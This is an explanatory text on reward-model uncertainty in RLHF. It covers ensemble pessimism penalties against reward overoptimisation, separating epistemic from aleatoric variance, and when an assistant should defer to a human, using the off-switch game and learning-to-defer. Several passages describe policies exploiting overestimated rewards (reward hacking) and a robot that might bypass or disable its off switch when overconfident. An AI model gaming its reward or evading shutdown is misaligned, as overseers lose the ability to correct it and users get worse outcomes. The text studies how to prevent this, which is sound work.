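In the pilot, an owner who tries subscriptions instead of a beach stall gives up 0.10 on average, while the first label is worth 0.27 to each similar owner who asks for advice later. One such later owner would be enough to justify the pilot if it had no other drawbacks. But the owner who takes the risk may not share in the benefit, so the developer has good reason to cover any losses.

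Valuing labels one at a time can make labels for noisy actions look worthless. If A's estimated mean were 0.30 below the best alternative's, one label would almost never change the recommendation, so it would be worth about 0.00004. A hundred labels would be worth 0.026, more than 600 times as much. The developer should therefore calculate the value of batches. If A were 1.5 behind, even perfect knowledge of its mean would be worth less than a millionth, so no batch would be worth buying.

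For Sunday opening, the value of more ratings depends on whose judgment the assistant is trying to predict. Ten labels for B are worth 0.09 if the aim is to satisfy the average judge, but the panel's average may reveal little about how much this owner values her Sundays. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses BALD to choose comparisons that reveal how a particular decision-maker weighs competing objectives. Asking the owner a few such questions about profit and free time could be worth more to her than ten strangers' ratings, and she can answer them the same day.

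## Penalising uncertain rewards

The effect of a pessimism penalty depends on which variance the developer deducts. For the bakery, the beach stall (A) and Sunday opening (B) still rank highest after a penalty on epistemic variance, but cheaper flour (D) ranks first when the same penalty is applied to total variance.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Selecting high estimates favours options whose value has been overestimated, and this effect grows with the size of the errors. Suppose an assistant can choose among 20 pieces of advice that are all truly worth 0.50, and the errors in the estimates are independent and average zero. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 1.09 if the errors have a variance of 0.10, and 2.17 if they have a variance of 0.80. If ten of the estimates have the lower variance and ten have the higher, the highest estimate comes from the higher-variance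 group more than 90% of the time. A penalty that grows with the error variance counteracts this effect.

The penalty is a practical safeguard against badly calibrated estimates, and a developer has to choose its size by judgment or experiment. It would be unnecessary if the developer knew in advance how the true values of advice are distributed, because they could then pull each estimate towards the average by the right amount. The highest corrected estimate would be right on average, and an owner who cared only about the average should follow it however large its epistemic variance. A neural reward model's estimates aren't guaranteed to be right on average, least of all for the unusual advice that optimisation tends to find.

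### Three rules for an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to turn the rewards R₁, …, R_k from k ensemble members into one score:

mean = (1/k) Σ R_i

worst member = min R_i

mean minus variance = mean − λ × (1/k) Σ (R_i − mean)²

The five members that gave bread subscriptions (C) rewards of −0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7 have a mean of 0.50 and a worst member of −0.70. With λ at 0.5, the third rule gives 0.18. (The variance here is 0.64 instead of the earlier 0.80 because this formula divides by five, not four.)

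Taking the mean isn't pessimistic, since one member that badly overrates an answer still pulls the score up. Taking the lowest reward prevents this unless every member overrates the answer. This method has no coefficient to tune, but it penalises uncertainty more heavily as the ensemble grows. If the members' rewards for C are normally distributed with a variance of 0.80, the lowest of five averages −0.54 and the lowest of twenty averages −1.17, although the data are the same. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) nevertheless prefers the minimum for its simplicity, and saves computation by attaching several linear heads to one shared language model.

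The coefficient λ in the third rule depends on the scale of the rewards. The hotel chain's amounts are ten times larger, so λ has to be a tenth as large to produce the same ranking. Another drawback is the computation needed to train several models, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as its reason for seeking an estimate that needs less.

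### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single principle. They start from a distribution p of possible rewards for an answer. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p:

effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p) }

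The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which makes low rewards more likely. Substituting this choice gives

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

A large β makes changes to p expensive, so the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest reward, which is the worst-member rule. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly

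μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β), so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1. For other distributions it is an approximation, and a poor one when β is small. The five rewards for subscriptions give:

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −2.70 |

In the last row, the approximation is far below −0.70, the lowest reward any member predicted. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the approximation as a default, because a small ensemble estimates the shape of the distribution even less accurately than its variance. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, so C's penalty of 0.40 could easily come out as 0.1 or 0.7.

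Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, which would remove the need to tune λ. That seems optimistic, because one of the reinforcement learning runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a λ of 0.1, while the suggestion would give 50 for that run's KL coefficient of 0.01. The researchers acknowledge that the two coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal.

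The derivation lowers uncertain rewards because it assumes an adversary, so it doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian model in which higher rewards make an answer more likely to count as optimal, and obtain the same formula with the signs reversed, μ + σ²/(2β) in the normal case. At β = 1, that would raise the reward for subscriptions to 0.90 and make them the top recommendation.

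The formula also treats all variance the same, whatever its source. Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, but they also offer their formula for any reward model that predicts a distribution. Their example is Dorka's quantile model, whose spread covers only aleatoric uncertainty. They describe the transition dynamics in RLHF as deterministic, which is true while a language model writes an answer, because each new word extends the text. But what happens in the year after someone receives business advice isn't deterministic. If p is the distribution of ratings a year later, the formula deducts for chance events such as the weather and for rater disagreement, as well as for missing knowledge.

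### The four options with a penalty

The table scores each of the bakery's options as mean − 0.5 × variance. The last two columns are for unlimited data, which removes the epistemic variance, assuming the means turn out to equal today's estimates.

| Advice | Total variance penalised | Epistemic variance penalised | Total, unlimited data | Epistemic, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
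| B: open on Sundays | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| C: bread by subscription | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

Penalising total variance makes D the best option, although its estimated mean is half that of A or B. An owner who chooses D on this basis gives up 0.30 on average. Since A, B and D have the same epistemic variance, penalising only that variance could not put D ahead of A or B at any λ. With the penalty on total variance, D ranks above both once λ exceeds about 0.35.

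More data doesn't correct the total-variance rule. Even when the developer knows every mean exactly, the rule still ranks D (0.275) above A and B (0.15). Subscriptions would now come first with 0.40, but only because their results vary little. They are still worth 0.10 less on average than A or B. Under the epistemic rule, the penalties shrink to zero as data accumulate, so the ranking eventually follows the means.

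Giving the same advice to many owners also reduces the variance of their average result due to outcome randomness, but not the epistemic variance. If 1,000 owners open beach stalls and their luck is independent, outcome randomness contributes only 0.0008 to the variance of their average result. Epistemic variance still contributes 0.10, because an estimate that is too high is too high for all of them. Shared weather weakens this argument for a single summer, but its effects average out over many summers, while an overestimate lasts until somebody corrects it.

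### What a penalty on disagreement favours

A penalty on rater variance lowers the score of advice that people judge differently, whether or not the model knows its value well. Opening on two Sundays a month, which averaged 0.28 in the earlier example, has a rater variance of 0.41, so with λ at 0.5 its score falls to 0.08. Suppose the assistant could instead tell owners to "review your opening hours regularly", which every judge considers worth 0.10. This suggestion has no rater variance, so it would keep its full score and rank higher. Training on such scores would push the policy towards bland advice that nobody objects to.

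The penalty doesn't even reliably protect people who would lose. Suppose advice to apply for a childcare grant is worth 3 to the 40% of judges with young children and 0 to everybody else. It averages 1.20 with a variance of 2.16, and the penalty reduces its score to 0.12. The advice makes nobody worse off, yet it scores almost the same as the empty suggestion about opening hours. Variance is the same whether a minority gains or loses, so a developer who wants to protect the worse-off group should use that group's average.

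Disagreement among raters is a better reason for caution when it reveals a mistake. If half the raters believed an assistant's false claim about a grant and the others checked it, the spread in their ratings would be a useful warning. A developer needs to know why raters disagree before deciding whether to lower the reward.

### Experiments with pessimistic rewards

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

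Under best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it, compared with the average single reward model. When the labels were noisy, the mean rule still overoptimised but the two pessimistic rules did not. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced quality.

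The researchers also tracked the ensemble's variance during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers on which the members disagreed. This is good evidence for penalising ensemble spread, even when label noise has widened it. It is weak evidence on whether to penalise the noise itself, because the researchers reversed labels at the same rate throughout, and a penalty that is the same for every answer leaves the ranking unchanged. For the bakery, the noise ranges from 0.05 for flour to 0.90 for beach stalls, so penalising it could change the ranking. The large reward model also gave each answer one fixed score, so no answer had a random outcome.

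*Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, found that optimising against one reward model often failed to improve the score from another model trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem, more so when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because all the members made similar errors.

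If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9, the variance between members is only a tenth of the error variance. For subscriptions, the ensemble's variance would be 0.08 instead of 0.80, and the penalty at λ = 0.5 would be 0.04 instead of 0.40. With the same correlation for flour, C would score 0.46 against 0.295 for D. Raising λ tenfold would fix this case, but the correlation is unlikely to be the same for all advice. If every member was trained on the same few shops that prospered after heavy discounts, they may all overrate discounts by the same amount. The penalty steers the policy away from errors on which members differ, so the errors it can still exploit are mostly those the members share.

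Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a single model, PURM, that predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each answer. They measure uncertainty by how much two of these distributions overlap:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with many other answers, and training uses the reward μ − 10u.

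This measure, u, responded to both conflicting labels and unfamiliar text, the two kinds of uncertainty that Sun and colleagues tested. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, u rose until half were reversed and then fell, as the reversed preference became the consistent one. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions and Chinese or Japanese text than on ordinary chat. Sun and colleagues present this response to both kinds as an advantage, and it does help detect unreliable scores. But with only one number and one coefficient, a developer can't penalise unfamiliar advice without also penalising advice on which labels conflict.

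The 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PURM reached a best win rate of 54.7% against answers from GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Training with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gave 49.1%. Using the lowest score from a five-member ensemble gave 50.3%, and using the mean score minus the variance gave 47.8%. The PURM policy also improved for longer, 960 steps against 640 with the ordinary model. The results depended on the size of the penalty, and at five times the chosen coefficient the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

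However, the overlap measure depends on the answers' means as well as their standard deviations. Suppose two answers both have a standard deviation of 0.3. If both have a mean of 0.6, they overlap completely, even if the model has excellent data on each. If an error raises one mean to 2.6, the overlap falls to 0.004, so an answer that the model greatly overrates can avoid most of the penalty.

Separate coefficients for two sources do appear in work by Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method divides an action's estimated value μ by a factor that grows with the spread σ_m between models and the spread σ_h between annotators, which Singha calls aleatoric:

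score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

In these experiments, α and β were both 0.5. The main test was a small grid in which some squares offered a tempting reward but were bad by the true measure. Five value estimators supplied σ_m, and three simulated annotators supplied σ_h. The number of visits to these traps was:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both spreads measured but not used | 13.5 |
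| Discount for annotator spread only | 9 |
| Discount for model spread only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Each discount helped by itself, and the combination helped most. But the simulated annotators disagreed about the traps by design. One rated them moderately attractive and another almost at random, so disagreement marked exactly the places to avoid. Singha explicitly assumes that errors in the reward tend to grow with both spreads. For Sunday opening, this is doubtful for the spread between judges, because they can disagree about a free day without any of them misjudging the profits. With λ at 1, the method would score A at 0.46 and B at 0.37, and the whole difference would come from the judges' disagreement.

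Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but gives those returns as 9.1 and −4.0, a gap of 13.1. For the largest grid, it reports 10 trap visits in one comparison and 274 in another. Dividing by uncertainty is a further problem for business advice, where rewards can be negative. Advice with a mean reward of −1.0 would score −0.5 instead if its uncertainty doubled the divisor, so the method would favour bad advice for being uncertain.

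### The case for penalising both

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of records without trying anything new. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that such a policy should avoid bad outcomes whether they come from missing knowledge or from chance, and they build a method on this idea. An owner who loses her bakery, for example, is equally badly off whether the cause was a gap in the training data or a wet summer.

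Their method trains an ensemble of models that predict what will happen after each action. It draws several possible next situations from the whole ensemble, makes the worse ones more likely, and trains the policy on the result. Members disagree about unfamiliar actions, and each member predicts a wide range of results for risky ones, so both kinds of action look bad. One common measure of risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst share of cases. If everything is normally distributed, the CVaR for the worst 10% is

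mean − 1.755 × √(outcome variance + epistemic variance)

Decision theory supports this joint treatment for an owner who makes the choice once. Suppose her satisfaction with a result z is −exp(−z/β), so a loss lowers her satisfaction more than an equal gain raises it. The smallest guaranteed result she would accept in place of the gamble is then −β log E[exp(−z/β)], where the average covers both the randomness of the year's outcome and the plausible hypotheses. This is the same formula that Hahami and colleagues use. For normal distributions with β = 1, it equals the mean minus half the combined variance. A cautious owner who decides rationally would therefore give a unit of epistemic variance the same weight as a unit of outcome variance.

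In one of the tests by Rigter and colleagues, an agent had to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuated. They ran the full method, a version with a single model, which was cautious only about chance, and a version without any risk aversion:

| Version | Average of the worst 10% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about both | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| Cautious about chance only | 61.3 | 80.1 |
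| No risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 |

Risk aversion doubled the result in bad cases but lowered the average by about 21 points. This makes it clearly worthwhile for someone who fears bad cases, but it is a choice about goals rather than a correction of the estimates. Nearly all of the improvement in bad cases came from caution about random outcomes. In a simulated HIV treatment, the full method did best both on average and in bad cases, although the results of the reduced versions varied widely between runs. On robot tasks without randomness, removing risk aversion often made training diverge. The penalty could only have helped there through its effect on epistemic uncertainty.

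This is a serious objection to penalising epistemic variance alone. But these tasks have no disagreeing judges, and the argument is not a reason to penalise rater variance. Deducting half the combined outcome and epistemic variance gives scores of 0.15 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.235 for D. A cautious owner who shares the average judge's view of Sundays should therefore open on Sundays, whereas under the rule based on total variance she would still choose the cheaper flour supplier.

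### A separate coefficient for risk

Risk aversion can still have its own place in the objective:

score = mean − λ_risk × (outcome variance + epistemic variance) − λ_error × epistemic variance

The coefficient λ_risk describes how much the owner minds an unpredictable result. The coefficient λ_error guards against overoptimisation, so it should depend on how hard the developer optimises the policy and how well the reward model is calibrated. Epistemic variance appears in both terms because it adds to the owner's risk and makes the policy more likely to exploit overestimated rewards.

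Compare a family with one bakery to a chain with forty bakeries whose luck is independent. The chain judges its average result per bakery, so the outcome variance shrinks to a fortieth, while an error in the estimated mean affects every branch. With both coefficients at 0.5, the scores are:

| Advice | Family with one bakery | Chain of forty |
|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| B: open on Sundays | 0.45 | 0.50 |
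| C: bread by subscription | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The family should prefer cheaper flour to a beach stall, but the chain should strongly prefer the stall. A single penalty on a label's variance would lead to the same choice for both. Separate terms also show how much average income an owner would give up for a steadier income, so the owner can decide whether it is worth it.

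Variance is a crude measure of the owner's risk when results are lopsided. Compare the supermarket bid, with its 5% chance of a result of 20, and the expansion on borrowed money, with its 5% chance of −20:

| Advice | Mean | Mean − half the variance | Exact formula, β = 1 | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket bid | 1.0 | −8.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Borrowed expansion | −0.05 | −10.5 | −17.0 | −9.5 |

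The variance penalty gives the bid a score of −8.5, nearly as bad as the score for a loan that could ruin the owner, even though the bid's worst possible result is 0. The exact formula and the CVaR both clearly distinguish the bid from the loan. A developer who gives risk its own term can use either measure for that term and keep the variance for epistemic uncertainty.

Rigter and colleagues suggest that future work adjust aversion to the two sources of uncertainty separately, which they say might matter when the estimates are poorly calibrated. They tuned their method's settings by running the resulting policies in the real task. A developer who waits a year for results can hardly do that, so the developer has to set λ_risk according to how much loss the owner can tolerate.

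### When the two variances can't be told apart

The separate terms need an estimate of epistemic variance that doesn't simply follow the noise. Suppose a share c of the label noise leaks into this estimate, for instance because ensemble members have memorised individual results. For owners who can absorb bad luck, λ_risk is zero and the scores of A and D become:

A: 0.60 − λ_error × (0.10 + 0.90c)

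D: 0.30 − λ_error × (0.10 + 0.05c)

With λ_error at 0.5, the stall stays ahead of D until c exceeds 0.71, so a rough separation is enough. With λ_error at 2, D overtakes the stall once c exceeds 0.18, so a heavy penalty requires a much cleaner estimate.

The opposite mistake, attributing epistemic variance to chance, is more dangerous. Suppose the owner can't open a stall or work on Sundays, which leaves subscriptions and flour. A correct penalty on epistemic variance scores them at 0.10 and 0.25. But if the model wrongly attributes 0.50 of the epistemic variance for subscriptions to chance and reports only 0.30, their score rises to 0.35 and they beat flour. The joint penalty avoids this error because moving variance between the outcome and epistemic columns leaves their sum unchanged, so subscriptions stay at 0.05 and flour at 0.235. For a cautious owner making a single decision, penalising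 the sum is safer when the split is unreliable, and to that extent Rigter and colleagues are right.

The joint penalty serves other owners less well. With it, the chain of forty bakeries would reject beach stalls because of luck that mostly averages out across its branches. Such owners would benefit from even a crude estimate of the epistemic part, such as the noise variance divided by the number of independent labels, plus an allowance for errors that all the labels or ensemble members share. Choosing the two coefficients by trial would be harder, because many pairs will produce nearly the same scores if the two estimates rise and fall together, as they did for most of the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested.

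Rater variance is easier to remove from the penalty, because a developer can measure it by having a second judge rate last year's outcomes. For Sunday opening, removing it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, even if the developer still can't separate luck from missing knowledge.

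## Deciding when to defer to a human

Deferring to a human is worthwhile only if the human has information the model lacks, or is entitled to decide something the model can't settle. A consultant may be able to help with subscriptions (C), and the owner with Sunday opening (B), but asking anyone about next summer's weather would only delay the beach stall (A).

### The gain from asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The aim was to find out when such a robot would leave its off switch working, but the same calculation applies to an assistant deciding whether to consult somebody.

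Let U be the value of the action to the human, with 0 for not acting. An assistant that decides alone can expect max(E[U], 0), because it acts only if the average is positive. If it asks a human who knows U, the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the expected result is E[max(U, 0)]. The difference is

gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a system can act alone or defer to a human who knows the action's value, U, and refuses when U is negative. Deferring never lowers the expected result, before counting the time and fees of asking. If U is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, acting alone has an expected result of 0.20. The human refuses 42% of the time, which raises the expected result to 0.51, a gain of about 0.31. If time and fees reduce the result by 0.05, the net gain is about 0.26.

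Now suppose the whole spread comes from luck after the decision. Like the assistant, the human knows only the mean of 0.2, so she also accepts. Deferring to her gains nothing and loses the 0.05. The U in the formula therefore has to be the value the human expects when she decides, not the result a year later.

If the spread comes from disagreement among people, each person knows their own U. When the advice affects only the person asked, the gain is again 0.31. When it affects everyone and the aim is the highest average, one person's answer reveals only that person's opinion. A randomly chosen person would block the action 42% of the time, which lowers the expected average from 0.20 to 0.12, so the problem becomes finding out who should decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains from leaving the choice to someone whose decision is unrelated to U, because that decision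 is no more useful than a random shutdown.

### A rule for each source

A person can usually settle only part of the uncertainty. In that case, the earlier formula for the value of new labels also gives the gain from asking. Here τ is the standard deviation of the shift that the answer would cause in the estimated value, and d is the distance between the current estimate and 0. The table applies the formula to the bakery, assuming that the assistant proposes one piece of advice, that refusing it is worth 0, and that half of each rater variance reflects differences in values, as it did for Sunday opening.

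| Advice | Gain from an expert who knows the true mean | Gain from an owner who knows her own values | Apparent gain, using total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| B: open on Sundays | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| C: bread by subscription | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

If an answer must be worth more than 0.05 to justify asking, the assistant should ask an expert about C and the owner about B, and ask nobody about A or D. An assistant that relied on total variance would also ask about the beach stall, where the answer is worth almost nothing.

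When its uncertainty is epistemic, the assistant should ask an informed expert or gather data, depending on the deadline. A subscription pilot gives more reliable evidence than a consultant's opinion, but not within three months. In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might prefer to learn from those first. That preference would be worrying if it led the robot to disable its off switch, but it is reasonable for the assistant to check the sales records before asking a consultant.

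When uncertainty comes from outcome randomness, the assistant should act on the expected value and the owner's stated risk tolerance. It may need to ask about that tolerance once, but discussing the weather again with the owner would not help it decide.

When raters disagree, the system should find the person with the right to decide. For Sunday opening, that is usually the owner. If the decision also binds a co-owner or the staff, a group or an authorised manager has to decide, using voting, averaging or another aggregation rule described earlier. In the 60–40 pool, taking the majority answer of three random judges instead of asking one would raise the chance of a yes from 60% to 65%, but would not make the answer any more correct for the people who have to work.

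### Learning whom to ask

Engineers have studied a simpler version of this decision since 1970. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes Chow's rule, under which a classifier answers only if the probability of its best answer is at least 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for declining relative to the penalty for an error. If λ is 0.1, the threshold is 90%. The rule treats the penalty for declining as fixed, whatever happens to the case next.

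Learning to defer replaces that fixed cost with the performance of the person who takes over. The system is trained to minimise its own loss on the cases it keeps, plus the expert's loss and the cost of asking on the rest. The best policy is to defer when

model's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of asking

Under squared error, the assistant's expected loss on a fresh label for C is 1.00, while an expert who knew the true mean would have an expected loss of 0.20. For A, the losses are 1.00 and 0.90, because the expert can't predict the weather either. Noise that neither can predict adds equally to both losses, so the difference between them is the epistemic variance, and the rule needs no separate term for outcome randomness.

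A developer can't get the same policy by training a model as usual and deferring wherever its confidence is low. Lin and colleagues report that common confidence-based training losses can miss the best combination of predictor and deferral rule even with unlimited data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provides a loss that avoids this problem and needs only samples of the expert's decisions. A method can also learn which expert to defer to. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test with three simulated experts, built from people's labels of images, who were each reliable on different categories. The method learned to send images to the more suitable expert, which made the answers it received more accurate.

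Delayed outcomes make this training slow. Suppose a consultant's forecasts for advice like C have an error variance of 0.40. Their expected squared error against a label is then 0.60, compared with 1.00 for the assistant's. Reliably detecting even this large advantage would take about 125 forecasts with known results, and each result takes a year. Until then, the developer has to rely on other evidence of expertise, such as how many subscription bakeries the consultant has worked with.

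### When the human can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. To analyse less extreme cases, they assume that the human allows the action with probability

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

so that mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. With the mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 1 used above, a β of 1 reduces the gain from 0.31 to 0.11. At a β of about 2.5, where the human accepts an action worth 1 only 60% of the time, the gain is gone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

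*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty is no remedy. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched its real uncertainty, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Treating outcome randomness as missing knowledge exaggerates uncertainty in this way, and would lead an assistant to constantly ask its owners about things they can't know.

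For outcomes a year away, the person's main weakness is likely to be forecasting. A consultant who recommends subscriptions learns slowly which recommendations were good, and each result includes luck. Hindsight judgments avoid the forecast, but they come after the decision. Suppose an expert's forecast of C's true mean contains an independent error. The assistant can let the expert decide, so that the expert accepts C whenever the forecast is positive, or it can combine the forecast with its own estimate, giving each the right weight. The gains over acting alone are:

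| Variance of the expert's forecasting error | Expert decides | Assistant weighs the forecast as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3.20 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

Letting the expert decide does harm once the error variance exceeds about 1.8, but the expert's forecast still has some value as evidence. The assistant should therefore usually ask for a forecast rather than a decision when the question is a factual one about the future. This requires that the assistant give the forecast the right weight and that the expert reach it independently. A consultant who has just read the assistant's enthusiastic case for subscriptions may only repeat it.

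The question of what the owner wants is different, because her verdict itself is what matters. But she may misjudge how she will feel after working fifty Sundays. Opening for four Sundays before committing to a year would replace part of her forecast with experience.

### Estimating where a judge is ignorant

A developer who uses a language model as a judge faces a similar choice, because experts can check only a few of its verdicts. Lail proposes a small Bayesian model for choosing them. For each item, the language model predicts how a pool of experts would divide, for example 60% for Sunday opening and 40% against. The Bayesian model treats that prediction as if it were a certain number of labels, which Lail calls trust, and adds the real labels:

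estimated share = (trust × predicted share + labels in favour) / (trust + number of labels)

With a trust of 5, the judge's prediction of 0.6 counts as much as five real labels. If there are also ten real labels, four of them in favour, the estimate is (5 × 0.6 + 4)/15, or 47%. A regression on labels already collected sets the trust for each item. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to labelled items. This method doesn't require retraining the judge.

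The denominator, trust plus labels, measures the total evidence. Two items with an estimated 50–50 split have the same total entropy, even if one estimate rests on total evidence of 5 and the other on 15. But under squared error, the value of one more label is proportional to 1/(evidence + 1)², so it is about seven times as high for the first item. Lail's main epistemic score, which is the same as BALD's, is the mutual information between the next label and the pool's true split. It also falls as evidence accumulates.

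Lail first tested the model on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the three sides. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete, and up to ten real rolls served as labels. The die's spread stood in for disagreement among experts, so the correct answer for each component was known. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the die's true spread. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the spread. As rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true value of 0.892.

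Deferring to a human when the judge's stated confidence was low did no better than deferring at random. The judge's confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 14.8 when it was informative enough for almost perfect predictions.

The dice show that the two parts can be separated, but not that separating them leads to better decisions. This judge predicted equal chances whenever it was ignorant, so high entropy and ignorance mostly coincided, and the difference between the rules disappeared in random variation. Lail therefore turned to ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Half of each pair's labels supplied the evidence and the other half the truth. Each rule chose a tenth of the pairs for further labels, and the score was the total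 reduction in error:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Total uncertainty did no better than chance. The epistemic ranking beat total uncertainty by 6.8 (95% interval 1.7 to 11.9), but it beat simply labelling the least-labelled pairs first by only 0.7 (interval −6.3 to 7.1). The fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, worth about five labels, so the epistemic ranking also mostly followed label counts. Lail had planned to use a different score, the value of one more label, as the main test. That score removed 12.7, and its lead over total uncertainty was inconclusive. The 15.0 comes from an exploratory comparison among seven rules.

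This is good evidence against sending experts the items with the highest total uncertainty when label counts vary. It doesn't yet justify using the regression instead of counting labels, which takes almost no effort. Lail says that a decisive test needs items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge, and no public dataset has both such items and enough labels for each. In Advice C, for example, a developer who counted every bakery's record as a label for subscriptions would conclude that there was plenty of evidence, so a person or a model has to estimate which records are relevant. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of irreducible spread. It could keep the assistant from asking needlessly about beach stalls, but it couldn't identify Sunday opening as a question for the owner.

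### Different routes for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A system can also use the two estimates to choose between different actions. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) did this for facial expressions. They trained an ensemble of five image models on faces that ten people had each labelled with an emotion, and split the entropy of the ensemble's prediction into expected entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). The system sends images with high epistemic uncertainty to human review, reports that the expression is ambiguous if only the aleatoric part is high, and accepts the ensemble's prediction for the rest. A system for business advice would similarly send the question about subscriptions to a consultant and tell the owner that people disagree about Sundays.

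The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among the human labellers. The researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted images to imitate unfamiliar inputs, and set the thresholds to reject 70% of the corrupted images. At those thresholds, routing by epistemic uncertainty kept 18.0% of the ambiguous but uncorrupted faces, about 1.8 times the 9.8% kept by using a single confidence score. It still sent most of the ambiguous faces to review as if they were unfamiliar. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces, although it would also have rejected many clear ones.

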